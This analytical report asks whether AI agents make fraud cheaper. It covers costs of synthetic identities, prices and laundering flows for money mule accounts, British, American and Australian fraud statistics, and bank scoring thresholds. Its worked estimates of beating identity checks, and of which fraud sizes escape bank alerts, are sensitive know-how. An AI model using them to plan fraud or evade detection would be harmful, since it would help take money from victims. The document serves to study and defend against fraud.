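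A study by Datos Insights and the identity-verification firm Mitek puts US unsecured credit losses at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. That growth of about 10% a year is compatible with TransUnion's series, which also ended 2025 well above its 2021 level. The Boston Fed quotes a figure of $35 billion for 2023 from the anti-fraud platform FiVerity, which is harder to reconcile with the other estimates because it is more than ten times TransUnion's exposure figure for that year.

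TransUnion suspects the dip in lending means criminals have moved their synthetic identities to less prepared sectors, such as education, healthcare and telecoms. That would make sense if those sectors pay out without checking credit history, as emergency benefit schemes did during the pandemic, but the company gives no count of synthetic identities in them.

### The price of a usable identity

TransUnion claims that one person with AI-generated identities and a form-filling agent can now do the work of a ten-person loan fraud ring. It describes no such case, so the claim is only an illustration. The error rates above allow a rougher estimate that is easier to check.

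If a bank combined the document checker that accepted 13.8% of forgeries with the liveness test that let 3.3% of fakes through, and the two failed independently, about one attempt in 220 would succeed. If a person spent an hour on each application, at $10 an hour, and bought a $15 document each time, an open account would cost about $5,500. An agent might spend $2.51 per application, which is what Fang and colleagues' agent spent in 2024 on a successful bank transfer. An account would then cost about $3,900 with the same $15 documents, or about $550 with home-made documents that cost almost nothing. One $15 document is a trivial expense, but 220 of them cost $3,300, most of the agent's $3,900 total.

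A fraudster willing to show their own face needs to beat only the document check, which takes about seven attempts and $180 of labour and documents. That is cheaper than using the agent, but it doesn't scale because the same face keeps turning up. Agents and image models therefore mainly help gangs that want accounts in bulk. Such a gang has to submit hundreds of applications without the bank linking them, and the estimate doesn't include the difficulty of doing so. In early 2026, SentiLink saw attackers whose internet connections looked legitimate to most anti-fraud systems, so linking applications is getting harder.

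Agents have probably lowered the cost of opening many accounts, at least where a bank relies on photographs. There is much less reason to think they have lowered the cost of an identity good enough to borrow $13,000, which still needs an unused number, money for repayments and months without a mistake. The US records fit this, since SentiLink's rate is still in its usual range and ought to have left it by now if synthetic borrowers had become far cheaper. Forged documents should help most with accounts that only receive stolen money. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), which covers a late 2025 survey of 403 US institutions, found that 69% had no experience of mule accounts opened with a synthetic identity, while two thirds had found mule accounts belonging to real customers whom criminals had deceived.

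## Bank and police records on money mules

Most mule accounts belong to real people, so a gang that wants hundreds of accounts has to find the account holders or someone who has already found them. In November 2026 Mumbai police arrested a man whom they accuse of supplying accounts to other criminals. According to Rediff's *How Mumbai Police Uncovered A Cyber Fraud Network* (2026), he recruited people to open bank accounts, collected their cash cards and paperwork, and sent these to an accomplice in Goa. Police seized 33 cards and papers for 48 accounts.

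### Recruits, bank staff and old accounts

One person can supply many accounts. Kuchik reports in *Khar Police Bust Mule Account Racket, Arrest Delivery Boy* that police accuse a 25-year-old delivery worker of opening 22 accounts, which received more than 74 million rupees (about $820,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar).

Bank insiders allegedly supply other mule accounts. In July 2026 Delhi police arrested a branch manager and five other people over a network that sold company accounts to fraudsters, according to IANS's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026). Police also accuse four people linked to a second bank of helping to open accounts without the required identity checks. They recovered 248 complete account kits and 28 fake company stamps. A gang doesn't need a better forgery, or an AI agent to submit it, if a bank employee will waive the identity check.

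Gangs also seem to prefer older accounts. In the Lloyds Bank data that Westmore and Owen analysed, about 60% of known mule accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old. A £500 payment looks less odd in an account that has received wages for years. An agent can open a new account in an afternoon but can't give it that history. The pattern may be different at newer payment firms, where customers have had less time to build a history.

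### Moving the money on

Money usually moves on from the account that receives the victim's payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines a "second-generation" mule account as one that receives money from another mule account rather than from the victim. Gangs split the money at this point, which makes each piece look more ordinary and spreads the risk of a freeze.

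At Lloyds, 57% of the money that left mule accounts went through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant bank transfer system, in 7,631 transfers averaging £532. Another 18% left in 12,336 card payments averaging £107, and 10% left as cash. Less than 15% of the money was still in the accounts after a day. Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so mules were probably spending some of the money themselves. But the company that received the most by card was a money-transfer business that British customers use mainly to send money to India, Pakistan and the Philippines.

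Card payments to large cryptocurrency exchanges came to £54,049, less than 1% of the £7.2 million in the sample. That is a minimum, because Lloyds can't see what happens after a transfer reaches another bank.

Cash ends the electronic trail, but someone has to collect it. Mumbai police accuse seven people of withdrawing stolen money from mule accounts before banks could freeze it, according to Dodmani's *Mumbai Police Bust Mule Account Racket; 7 Arrested, ₹10 Lakh Cash Seized*.

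### What an account costs and how long it lasts

In the Indian city of Indore, a savings account with its card and linked SIM sold for 15,000 to 20,000 rupees ($170 to $220) and a current account for 100,000 to 150,000 rupees ($1,100 to $1,700), according to police cited in Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraud*. These prices are rough because they come from suspects under questioning, but the savings account price is close to the A$200 that criminals have offered Australians. Current accounts probably cost more because Indian businesses use them, so large, frequent receipts look normal.

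These prices are far smaller than the sums that pass through the accounts. The table gives averages calculated from four police cases. The Nagpur figures come from The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026), the Indore ones from Free Press Journal's *₹3.42 Crore Cyber Money Trail Cracked In Indore*, and the Spanish ones from SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026).

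| Case | Accounts | Money received | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai delivery worker | 22 | $820,000 | $37,000 |
| Nagpur, rented accounts | 104 | $11.1 million | $107,000 |
| Spain, investment and invoice fraud | 920 | $107 million | $116,000 |
| Indore, one account within a month | 1 | $380,000 | $380,000 |

The averages are probably too high for a typical mule account, because police publicise their largest cases and money that passes between two accounts in the same network may count twice. Even so, the $220 rent is only 0.6% of the lowest average in the table. If mules and launderers keep roughly 30% of the money from large scams, as the worked example assumed, most of that share must go to recruiters, managers and launderers, because renting the account costs so little.

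How long a mule account lasts is much less clear. The Indore account received its $380,000 within a month, and in the Home Office survey most people's involvement in muling lasted less than a month. Neither figure measures the time from an account's first stolen payment to its closure, so "a few weeks at most" is a guess. The Lloyds account ages include the years before a criminal used the account, so they can't fill the gap.

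For small scams, the number of payments an account can take matters more than how many days it lasts. If 1% of targets pay in the $70 furniture scam, banks stop half the payments, and each account costs $200, a gang using a model breaks even at about three payments per account, and would still need about three if the model were free.

### British counts

UK Finance's intelligence unit counted 12,438 mules "disrupted" in 2025. "Disrupted" could mean anything from a frozen account to an arrest, and the count depends on how hard banks looked for mules as well as how many there were.

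In its foreword to the same report, the vendor BioCatch says reported mule activity rose 16% in 2025 at nine British institutions with more than 100 million accounts. BioCatch sells mule detection, and a bank that starts using better software will report more mules. The company calls agentic AI "likely the next force multiplier" for criminals, so even a firm with a commercial interest in the threat placed it mostly in the future.

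Cifas recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57% of them and people under 21 for 17%. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes part of the rise to better detection and to a new filing category, "funds received – money muling", that Cifas introduced in 2025. Cifas counted more than 22,000 cases in that category in all of 2025, and the rise looks much smaller beside that figure.

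If the annual and half-yearly figures count the same thing, about 7,700 of the 22,000 fell in the first half of 2025 and about 14,300 in the second. The 13,000 in early 2026 would then be a slight drop from the previous six months. If agents were rapidly expanding the supply of mules, the count should have risen between those two periods, unless banks were missing more of them.

### The 41-times finding

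Fraudsters can receive stolen money through some firms much more easily than others. In *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees British payment systems, found that smaller firms received fraud at 41 times the rate of the 14 largest banking groups, measured by value. The figure covers payments made before 7 October 2024, when the reimbursement rule made receiving banks liable for half of each refund.

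The same document implies a much smaller gap for the typical pound. Smaller firms received 34% of the stolen money and handled 19% of consumer payments by value. Dividing each group's share of fraud by its share of payments puts the smaller firms' rate at about 2.2 times that of the large banks. By number of payments, smaller firms had 48% of the fraud and 10% of the traffic, which makes their rate about eight times as high.

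The most likely explanation is that the 41 averages the rates of individual firms, so a tiny firm with a very high rate counts as much as a large one. PSR (2024) compared average rates in the same way for 2023 and got 18. The increase from 18 to 41 is weak evidence that the problem is worsening, because the later data stop in October and the mix of small firms can change. The large banks also supplied all the figures on small firms, and they couldn't always identify where a payment had gone.

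Still, a few firms stand out. Nearly 11% of payments to Guavapay customers were fraudulent, and another regulator has since barred the firm from taking new customers. Three smaller firms together handled 3% of payments but received 15% of all APP losses. A gang that wants to open accounts in bulk needs only a few firms with weak checks, so the average quality of banks' checks is a poor guide to how many accounts it can open.

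### Arrests across Europe

Each year, Europol and partners including the European Banking Federation run the European Money Mule Action, an operation against money mules. The federation published the results for 2021 to 2023 in European Banking Federation (2021), *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

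| Year | Arrests | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,803 | 18,351 | 324 | 57 |
| 2022 | 2,469 | 8,755 | 222 | 39 |
| 2023 | 1,013 | 10,759 | 474 | 23 |

The totals count the mules police found in a few months of effort. They can't show a trend in muling, because the number of countries and months covered changed. Police probably also miss a larger share of recruiters than of mules, because a mule's name is on the account, so the ratio of mules to recruiters probably overstates how many people one recruiter manages. Even at 23 mules per recruiter, a recruiter dealt with a modest number of people on average, and an agent might scale up that kind of work.

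### What an agent could take over

Recruitment messaging is the easiest task to automate. An agent can write a fake job advert, answer applicants at any hour and reassure those who hesitate. Westmore and Owen list fake jobs among the usual ways of recruiting mules, along with coercion and romance fraud, in which the victim of one scam is persuaded to receive money from another. Recruitment through fake jobs or romance fraud is itself a scam, so it should get cheaper for the same reasons as other scams.

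It is less clear that cheaper messages would bring in many more mules. Most of the muling in the Home Office survey began with a request from someone the mule already knew. An agent that writes to strangers doesn't have that relationship, although the compound insiders' account of romance-baiting suggests that a stranger can build one in a few weeks. Mules also have to carry out tasks. The Spanish network used 67 outside accomplices as mules, and police seized more than 170 smartphones that they believe the gang used to make transfers.

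The forgery tests suggest that opening accounts can be partly automated, but this produces only new accounts, and more than half of the Lloyds mule accounts were old.

Moving money doesn't require a language model. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that produces test data for banks' anti-money-laundering software. Its programs follow fixed rules to split sums, send them through several layers of accounts and vary the timing, without learning or conversing. This is only a simulation, but it shows that any gang with a competent programmer could have automated its transfers before agents existed. An agent might help when something goes wrong, for example by telling a mule what to say when the bank calls.

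### Tracing mules across banks

A single transfer out of a mule account usually looks normal. Banks can find more mule accounts by treating their records as a network that links accounts, customers, addresses and payees. Two accounts are close together in this network if they share a registered address or pay the same stranger. A detection model scores an account partly by the activity of the accounts near it.

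Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, tested a network model on five years of Indian bank records with 94,063 labelled accounts, 2.6% of them confirmed mules. The model found nine in ten of the mules in a test group kept out of its training data, and 83% of the accounts it flagged were mules. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine accounts. The best conventional model, trained on the same evidence, found 115 fewer of the roughly 373 mules in the test group.

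Performance in daily use would probably be worse. If only one account in 1,000 were a mule, the same error rates would mean that about 15% of flagged accounts were mules. Ahmad and Deodhar also scored each mule on its records up to the day before investigators flagged it. This prevents the model from using the investigation's results, but by then the account may have passed on most of its stolen money. The test doesn't measure how many days earlier the model could have caught the mule, which would be more useful for a bank to know.

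Money is harder to trace once it moves to another bank. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) points out that network methods need the full set of transactions, which is often unavailable because each institution holds its own records. The first bank sees the money leave and the second sees an ordinary receipt, but neither sees the whole chain of transfers.

Sharing lists of known mule accounts helps only partly. India's Suspect Registry has circulated more than two million "first-layer" mule accounts to banks, according to Ahmad and Deodhar. In Britain, UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. A list can protect the next person who tries to pay a listed account, but it does little for people who have already paid, given that more than half the money at Lloyds had gone within an hour.

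### Asking scammers for their account numbers

Ideally, banks would learn of a mule account before any victim pays into it. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system that tries to find such accounts by posing as a victim. The system wrote to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used, using a ChatGPT-based model to draft replies under ten invented identities. Over five months, 1,285 of the scammers (48.7%) answered, and 466 conversations (17.7% of those started) produced the details of an account for receiving money. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days and about a fifth within 24 hours.

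A person reviewed every message before it went out, so the system was not fully autonomous. For 120 days the reviewers sent the model's drafts unchanged, and for the other 34 days they could edit them. In the unedited period 17.8% of conversations produced an account, compared with 17.3% in the edited period, so the model persuaded about as well without help. Disclosures took 3.8 days on average in the edited period and 8.9 in the unedited one, though the shorter period left less time for slow conversations to succeed.

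Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives a success rate of about 32% among scammers who replied, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%. Elsewhere, it gives the number of successful conversations as 509 and as 33. The 17.7% figure is the safest because it matches its underlying counts.

The defenders sent about 20 messages for each account they identified. If a reviewer spent a minute on each message, at $10 an hour, the labour would cost about $3.40 per account, while the gang would pay $170 or more to replace a savings account. This comparison assumes that the bank closes the account and each conversation yields a different one. Siadati and colleagues passed the details to financial institutions but don't report how many accounts were new to the banks or how many the banks closed. Siadati also works for Cybera, which has an interest in those figures.

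### Whether accounts limit cheap scams

The low price of accounts is the best argument against a shortage. If mule accounts were the scarcest thing a gang buys, sellers could charge a large share of what an account earns, and a savings account that might receive $37,000 or more would not sell for $220. Competition between gangs should bid up middlemen's prices even if the people lending the accounts don't know their value and middlemen keep most of the difference. Current accounts sell for five to ten times as much as savings accounts, so any shortage is more likely to be in accounts that can take large sums without attracting attention.

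BioCatch's British data are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Scam attempts rose 62% in 2025, nearly four times as fast as reported mule activity. That gap would be expected if gangs could persuade more people to pay than their mule accounts could handle. It could equally mean that banks blocked more attempts, or that gangs put more payments through each account.

The supply of mule accounts is probably the main limit on scams that take small sums from many victims. In these scams, accounts cost far more than conversations with victims, and the gang loses money if banks close each account after two payments. Supply is probably not the main limit on scams that take thousands of dollars from each victim, because one $10,000 payment would buy about 50 savings accounts. If banks closed mule accounts sooner, they would hurt small scams most, which are the ones that AI agents make newly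 attractive.

The most important direct evidence about agents is missing. British counts don't separate mules recruited by software from those recruited by a friend, and there appears to be no published figure for accounts opened by fraudsters' agents. The only agent-like system with measured results in this area is used for defense. In a study by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers installed an app at the request of an agent they had known for a week, but there seems to be no trial of whether people would lend an agent a bank account.

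## What national fraud statistics show

Mule records can't show whether agents are running scams, but if gangs used agents widely, the national totals should reflect it. Gangs would start to pursue people with little money, so cases should rise faster than losses, lowering the average loss. Authorised fraud should also outgrow unauthorised fraud, because a thief with a stolen card number has less need to talk to the victim. If Herley's model is right, attempts should grow faster than the number of victims.

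### Britain in 2025

UK Finance reported that British fraud cases rose 11% in 2025 to 4.06 million, while losses rose 4% to £1.28 billion. Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million, while unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million (UK Finance, 2026).

The overall pattern of more numerous, smaller thefts is misleading because it combines two kinds of fraud whose average losses moved in opposite directions. It comes from unauthorised fraud, which made up 94% of cases. The average card case was £158, down from £410 in 2015. That fall began long before criminals had language models, and UK Finance attributes much of it to one-time passcodes and stronger customer checks. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where agents should matter most, cases rose only 7% and the average loss increased from about £2,090 to £2,320.

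The averages in this table are calculated from UK Finance's totals.

| APP scam type | Cases in 2025 | Losses in 2025 | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 (+5%) | £118.1m (+20%) | £592 | £671 |
| Advance fee | 24,080 (+38%) | £58.4m (+65%) | £2,020 | £2,430 |
| Impersonation, other | 18,435 (−7%) | £36.9m (−1%) | £1,880 | £2,000 |
| Investment | 14,893 (+26%) | £221.5m (+40%) | £13,400 | £14,900 |
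| Romance | 6,335 (+22%) | £39.2m (+23%) | £6,100 | £6,200 |
| Impersonation, police or bank | 6,016 (−23%) | £55.5m (−18%) | £8,700 | £9,200 |
| Invoice and mandate | 2,305 (−2%) | £41.3m (−4%) | £18,300 | £17,900 |
| CEO | 197 (−29%) | £5.6m (−53%) | £43,000 | £28,400 |

The average loss rose in six of the eight types. Purchase scams, the closest match to Squire's free furniture example, fit the prediction poorly. Their number grew 34% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, so growth slowed while models were getting much cheaper. Investment scams, with losses of about £15,000 each, accounted for £63 million of the £92 million rise in APP losses.

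The rise in romance scams is more consistent with an effect from AI agents. Cases rose for the fifth year running, by more than 20% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 12% and 14% in the two years before. Payments per case also rose across all APP fraud, from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.09 in 2025, as one would expect if it cost gangs less to ask victims for money again. But nearly half of the extra payments came from advance fee scams, in which the victim pays a fee or deposit for something that never arrives.

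Cases of police and bank impersonation fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, even though cloned voices should help scammers sound convincing on the phone. CEO fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's boss to order an urgent payment, fell to 197 cases, the fewest on record. UK Finance also calls the CEO fraud losses a record low, but its own table has a lower figure for 2020. UK Finance credits public campaigns and payment warnings for the fall in bank impersonation. Warnings work less well in purchase, investment and romance scams, because the victim is paying the person they meant to pay.

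APP losses were slightly higher in 2021, at £583.2 million, than in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so gangs stole that much without it.

### The first half of 2026

UK payment fraud losses rose 8% year on year to £659.5 million in the first six months of 2026, and APP losses rose 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The number of cases fell from 2.07 million to 1.78 million, according to BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%*. On its face, this drop contradicts the idea that agents are causing a surge in small scams.

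The whole drop came from unauthorised fraud, where cases fell 17%. APP cases rose 25% to 138,345. Since unauthorised losses fell only 2%, the average unauthorised theft grew by about 18%, reversing the trend towards many small card thefts that UK Finance had highlighted a few months earlier. The average APP loss fell about 2%. So the 2026 figures match the prediction better than the 2025 ones, even though the headline number moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

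Advance fee scams match it best. Cases more than doubled while losses rose 73% to £34 million, so the average loss fell by at least 13%. UK Finance's intelligence for 2025 suggested that criminals were taking deposits for cars and holiday rentals that did not exist, which is similar to the furniture scam but with higher prices. An agent could do this well, but people were already doing plenty of it, since banks recorded more advance fee cases in 2022 than in 2025.

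The timing of the rise fits the AI explanation less well. UK Finance (2025) counted 110,747 APP cases and £257.5 million of losses in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves about 137,000 cases and £319 million for the second half, almost the same as in early 2026. APP fraud therefore jumped once, in the middle of 2025, and then stayed level. Christmas shopping may have inflated the second half, and the jump could reflect a new tool that many gangs adopted at once. But steadily cheaper models should produce more gradual growth.

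Narrower figures cover open banking, in which a customer starts a bank transfer through another company's app. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) found that fraud cases were more frequent but smaller in the first quarter of 2026, with an average loss of £676. This matches the predicted pattern, but it covers only one quarter and one payment method. Firms told Open Banking Limited that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but had not fundamentally changed.

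### Attempts against victims

UK Finance counts an APP case only when somebody has lost money, so its totals exclude failed scams. The main British figure for attempts comes from BioCatch, which reported a 62% rise in 2025. That increase and the 7% rise in APP cases together look very much like Herley's curve.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because BioCatch counts whatever its software flags as an attempt. Better detection alone would raise the figure, as it would BioCatch's mule counts. BioCatch also reported a 112% rise in fraud with stolen devices. Stealing an unlocked phone doesn't require a language model, so a general change in crime or detection probably raised both numbers.

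### American and Australian totals

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 26%, in 1,008,597 complaints, according to PPC Land, a site that covers online advertising. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the center received 859,532 complaints in 2024. The number of complaints therefore rose, as predicted, by about 17%, but the average loss per complaint also rose, from roughly $19,300 to $20,700.

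Small scams are hard to detect in dollar totals. Goods that never arrived or were never paid for, the nearest American category to purchase scams, cost victims $503 million in 2025, according to the FBI. If those losses had doubled, the national total would have risen by only 2.4%. Investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, largely determines whether the total rises or falls. Investment scams also caused the largest losses in the Federal Trade Commission's own consumer reports, at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

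Most fraud is never reported to either agency. The Federal Trade Commission has estimated that Americans may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024 once unreported fraud is included, nearly twelve times the losses reported to the FBI that year. A small change in people's willingness to report could therefore cause a large change in reported losses. If true losses had stayed at $195.9 billion, the FBI's 26% increase would require only that the share reported to it rise from 8.5% to 10.7%. This calculation is rough because the two agencies don't cover quite the same frauds.

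In Australia, a change in the mix of reports may have raised the average reported scam loss. Reports to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, fell 20.8% in 2025 to 167,667, while the average loss rose 30% to A$1,762, according to CFOtech Australia's *Australia scam losses rise as reports fall in 2025* (2026), which relays an insurance broker's analysis. Fewer, larger scams would be the opposite of the prediction. But the ACCC, the consumer regulator, says reports of text message scams dropped from 77,365 to 29,058. That drop is larger than the entire fall in Scamwatch reports, so if both counts come from the same service, as seems likely, all other reports rose slightly. Many people report a scam text without having lost anything, so fewer of these reports would raise the average even if the scams themselves had not changed.

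The regulator found that reports of online scams in which somebody lost money rose 31.8% and losses rose 21%, so the average loss fell about 8%. This fits the prediction well, and online scams are the part of the data where agents would be most useful. Combined losses across Australia's main reporting bodies rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams*.

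### Reports that name AI

Since banks can't see who wrote the messages, the official counts of AI fraud depend on what victims report.

The most quoted British figure is a 370% rise in reports where AI was "actively identified as an enabler", which RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* takes from the national reporting service's annual assessment. City of London Police (2026), who run the service, announced a 395% rise, from 193 reports in the year to March 2025 to 956 in the following year, with losses rising from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The service recorded £3.2 billion of fraud losses in the later year, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*, so the AI reports account for 0.3% of those losses.

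A fivefold rise from so low a base is weak evidence that AI fraud grew. Suppose AI played a part in 10,000 reported frauds in each year. If 2% of those victims noticed and mentioned it in the first year and 10% in the second, the count would rise by about as much as it did, with no increase in AI fraud. News stories about deepfakes make victims more likely to suspect one, and victims are more likely to mention AI when an officer or a form asks about it.

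The police also replaced Action Fraud, a widely criticised reporting service, with Report Fraud over the winter. The number of people reporting a financial loss from a hacked account rose from 226 to 2,325 that year, and 92% of the later reports came in the second half of the year, as the new system arrived. Police warned that some of the increase reflected better recording. Their warning was about hacked accounts, not AI, but the tenfold rise in that related category makes the fivefold rise in AI-related reports look unremarkable.

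The FBI published its first AI category for 2025, so there is no trend yet. The category had 22,364 complaints, 2.2% of the total, and $893 million in losses. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the figure for all complaints, because investment scams made up $632 million of the losses. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Small scams run by agents hardly show up in a category like this, because someone who has lost $70 on a patio set has less reason to find out how it was done than someone who has lost $40,000 to a fake celebrity endorsement.

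Shadow AI Watch, a site that tracks AI risks, quotes the FBI as saying that it finds these cases through complainants' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. The FBI's count could also be too high in places, because a keyword search would presumably pick up victims of a fake "AI trading" fund, a fraud that needs no AI.

AI's share of reported losses is therefore 4.3% in America and 0.3% in Britain. The gap probably comes mostly from how each agency finds and labels cases, since the criminals targeting the two countries have access to the same models and often work from the same compounds.

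These labels also mainly cover uses of AI that wouldn't change contact costs. British victims most often described videos of trusted public figures promoting an investment, though some mentioned chatbots. Such a video replaces an actor or an advert. Victims of a competent agent may never suspect they dealt with one, so the count could fall as agents improve. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't measure the losses AI caused, because some of those gangs would have stolen the money anyway.

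### Other reasons for the rise

UK Finance told the press that AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). In its annual report, UK Finance's notes on each scam type give more ordinary explanations, such as fraudulent social media adverts for investments and fake deposits for cars. The British government's National Assessment Centre lists generative AI, ready-made fraud products and social engineering among the things lowering the barriers.

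Instant payments make stolen money hard to recover, but they don't explain the recent rise, since Faster Payments' share of APP losses fell from 83% in 2020 to 80% in 2025. The fastest growth was in international payments, where losses rose 40% to £69.6 million, and in transfers between accounts at the same bank, where the number of fraudulent payments rose from 4,868 to 17,959. Which? (2026) points out that the reimbursement rule covers neither type and sees their growth as a sign of AI-driven scams. But more persuasive scams should increase fraud across all payment types. A shift towards these two looks more like gangs steering victims to routes that banks watch less closely.

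Social media advertising is a more plausible cause of growth in fraud, at least for investment scams, because an advert can find thousands of willing targets without anyone starting a conversation. But the number of APP cases that began online has been roughly flat. Online sources accounted for 78% of cases in 2022, 66% in 2025 and 58% in the first half of 2026. Multiplying these shares by total cases gives roughly 162,000 in 2022, 164,000 in 2025 and 80,000 in the first half of 2026. Cases of unknown origin rose from 1% to 11% between 2022 and 2025, and probably include some online scams. The shares also come from a subset of cases and rely on what victims told their banks.

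Better reporting explains part of the rise in the police figures. Investment fraud reports rose 31% in 2025 to 34,673, and City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) says more fraud was not the only reason. Romance fraud reports rose 29%, partly because victims were more aware and more confident about coming forward, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). But banks, which use a separate system that the police changes didn't affect, also recorded rises of 26% in investment fraud and 22% in romance fraud. The rise in these scams is therefore probably real, even if the police growth rates are a little high.

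The cause may also be older than the 2025 record suggests. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded. Many of the cases in the 2025 record began when models were worse and more expensive, and losses caused by an agent deployed this autumn may not appear until 2027 or later.

Gangs can use the same models against any country, so if AI were the main influence on scam losses, those losses should be rising nearly everywhere. In Singapore, they fell from more than S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Chua, 2026, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*). A few very large cases can change the total in such a small country. But a drop of at least 18%, while British APP losses rose 22% over the same six months, suggests that local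 conditions still matter more than how cheaply AI can converse with victims.

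## Measured effects of bank and card-network controls

Banks and card networks directly control one of those local conditions because they can stop a payment before it leaves. In the profit formula, their checks raise s, the share of the money that banks stop or recover.

### Scoring a payment

When a customer orders a payment, software scores its risk by comparing it with the customer's past payments and with known frauds. It checks details such as the amount, the device, whether the customer has paid the receiving account before, and how many payments have left the customer's account in the past few minutes. According to its *Biannual Threats Report* (2025), Visa scores every card transaction and can block an attempt within milliseconds. The bank allows payments that score below a threshold it sets, and refuses the rest, delays them or asks the customer for further proof.

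A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest payments, which vastly outnumber frauds. Suppose a million payments include 100 frauds, and the bank's system catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments. Suppose also that each false alarm costs the bank £5 in staff time and customer goodwill. The table shows the result, and what happens if fraud attempts double.

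| Per million payments | 100 frauds | 200 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 80 | 160 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 40 |
| Honest payments flagged | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Honest payments flagged per fraud stopped | 62 | 31 |
| Smallest fraud worth stopping | £312 | £156 |

Doubling the number of fraud attempts doubles losses but adds less than 2% to the number of alarms, because nearly all alarms concern legitimate payments. Each alarm also becomes nearly twice as likely to indicate fraud. This gives the bank a reason to lower its alarm threshold and catch more than 80% of fraud, since the additional fraud prevented offsets part of the cost of stricter controls.

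The last row matters most for distributed scams. On these numbers, even a bank that counts its customers' losses as its own would lose money by stopping £50 frauds if there were fewer than about 625 of them per million payments, so small scams are safer for the fraudster while they are rare.

The example also assumes that the system catches new frauds as often as old ones. If the extra 100 attempts looked more ordinary and the system caught only 40% of them, 80 frauds in total would get through instead of 40. These rates are illustrative. UK Finance publishes no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers its members inconvenience for each fraud they stop.

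### Where "70p in every £1" comes from

UK Finance says British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025 and lost £703.4 million, which means they prevented 70p of every £1 attempted. The loss figure is fairly reliable because cardholders complain about losses, but the figure for fraud stopped is much less reliable because UK Finance doesn't define a prevented attempt.

A thief might try to spend £500 on a stolen card four times, fail each time, and then get £150 through. A bank that records every refusal would report stopping 93% of the attempted fraud, while one that records a single attempt per card would report 77%, although the thief gets £150 in both cases. Software that retries automatically could therefore raise the prevention rate without any improvement in the bank's defences. UK Finance takes the 11% rise in the sum stopped as a sign of more attacks, while BioCatch's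 foreword to the same report presents prevented losses as outpacing criminals' gains, and both could be right.

The share of attempted fraud that UK banks stop has been steadier than the amount. UK Finance reported that they stopped £870 million in the first half of 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, banks stopped £810.5 million and lost £343.5 million, so the share stopped was again 70%.

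Banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025, so the share that succeeded fell by a fifth. But the value of attempted fraud also rose by a fifth, so losses fell by only 4%. Card fraud as a share of card spending, which can be measured without defining an attempt, fell from 8.4p per £100 in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect growth in low-risk spending, but it is better evidence than the 70p figure that card controls work.

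UK Finance gives no such figure for APP fraud and doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that banks can't confirm an attempt. If a bank blocks a card payment and asks the customer "was this you?", a "no" confirms that someone attempted fraud. In an APP scam, the customer answers "yes" because they are making the payment themselves. If a customer abandons a transfer after a warning, the bank can't tell whether it stopped a scam, put off an honest buyer, or led a victim to pay from another bank.

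### Tokens in place of card numbers

A token is a substitute number that stands in for the real card number in a phone wallet or at a particular shop. A thief who steals a token can't use it elsewhere, so tokens make stolen databases less valuable. Criminals have responded by registering victims' cards in their own digital wallets, which UK Finance says they often do by tricking cardholders out of a one-time passcode. Tokens have thus added the cost of contacting victims to a kind of fraud that used to require no contact, and cheap AI agents could reduce that cost.

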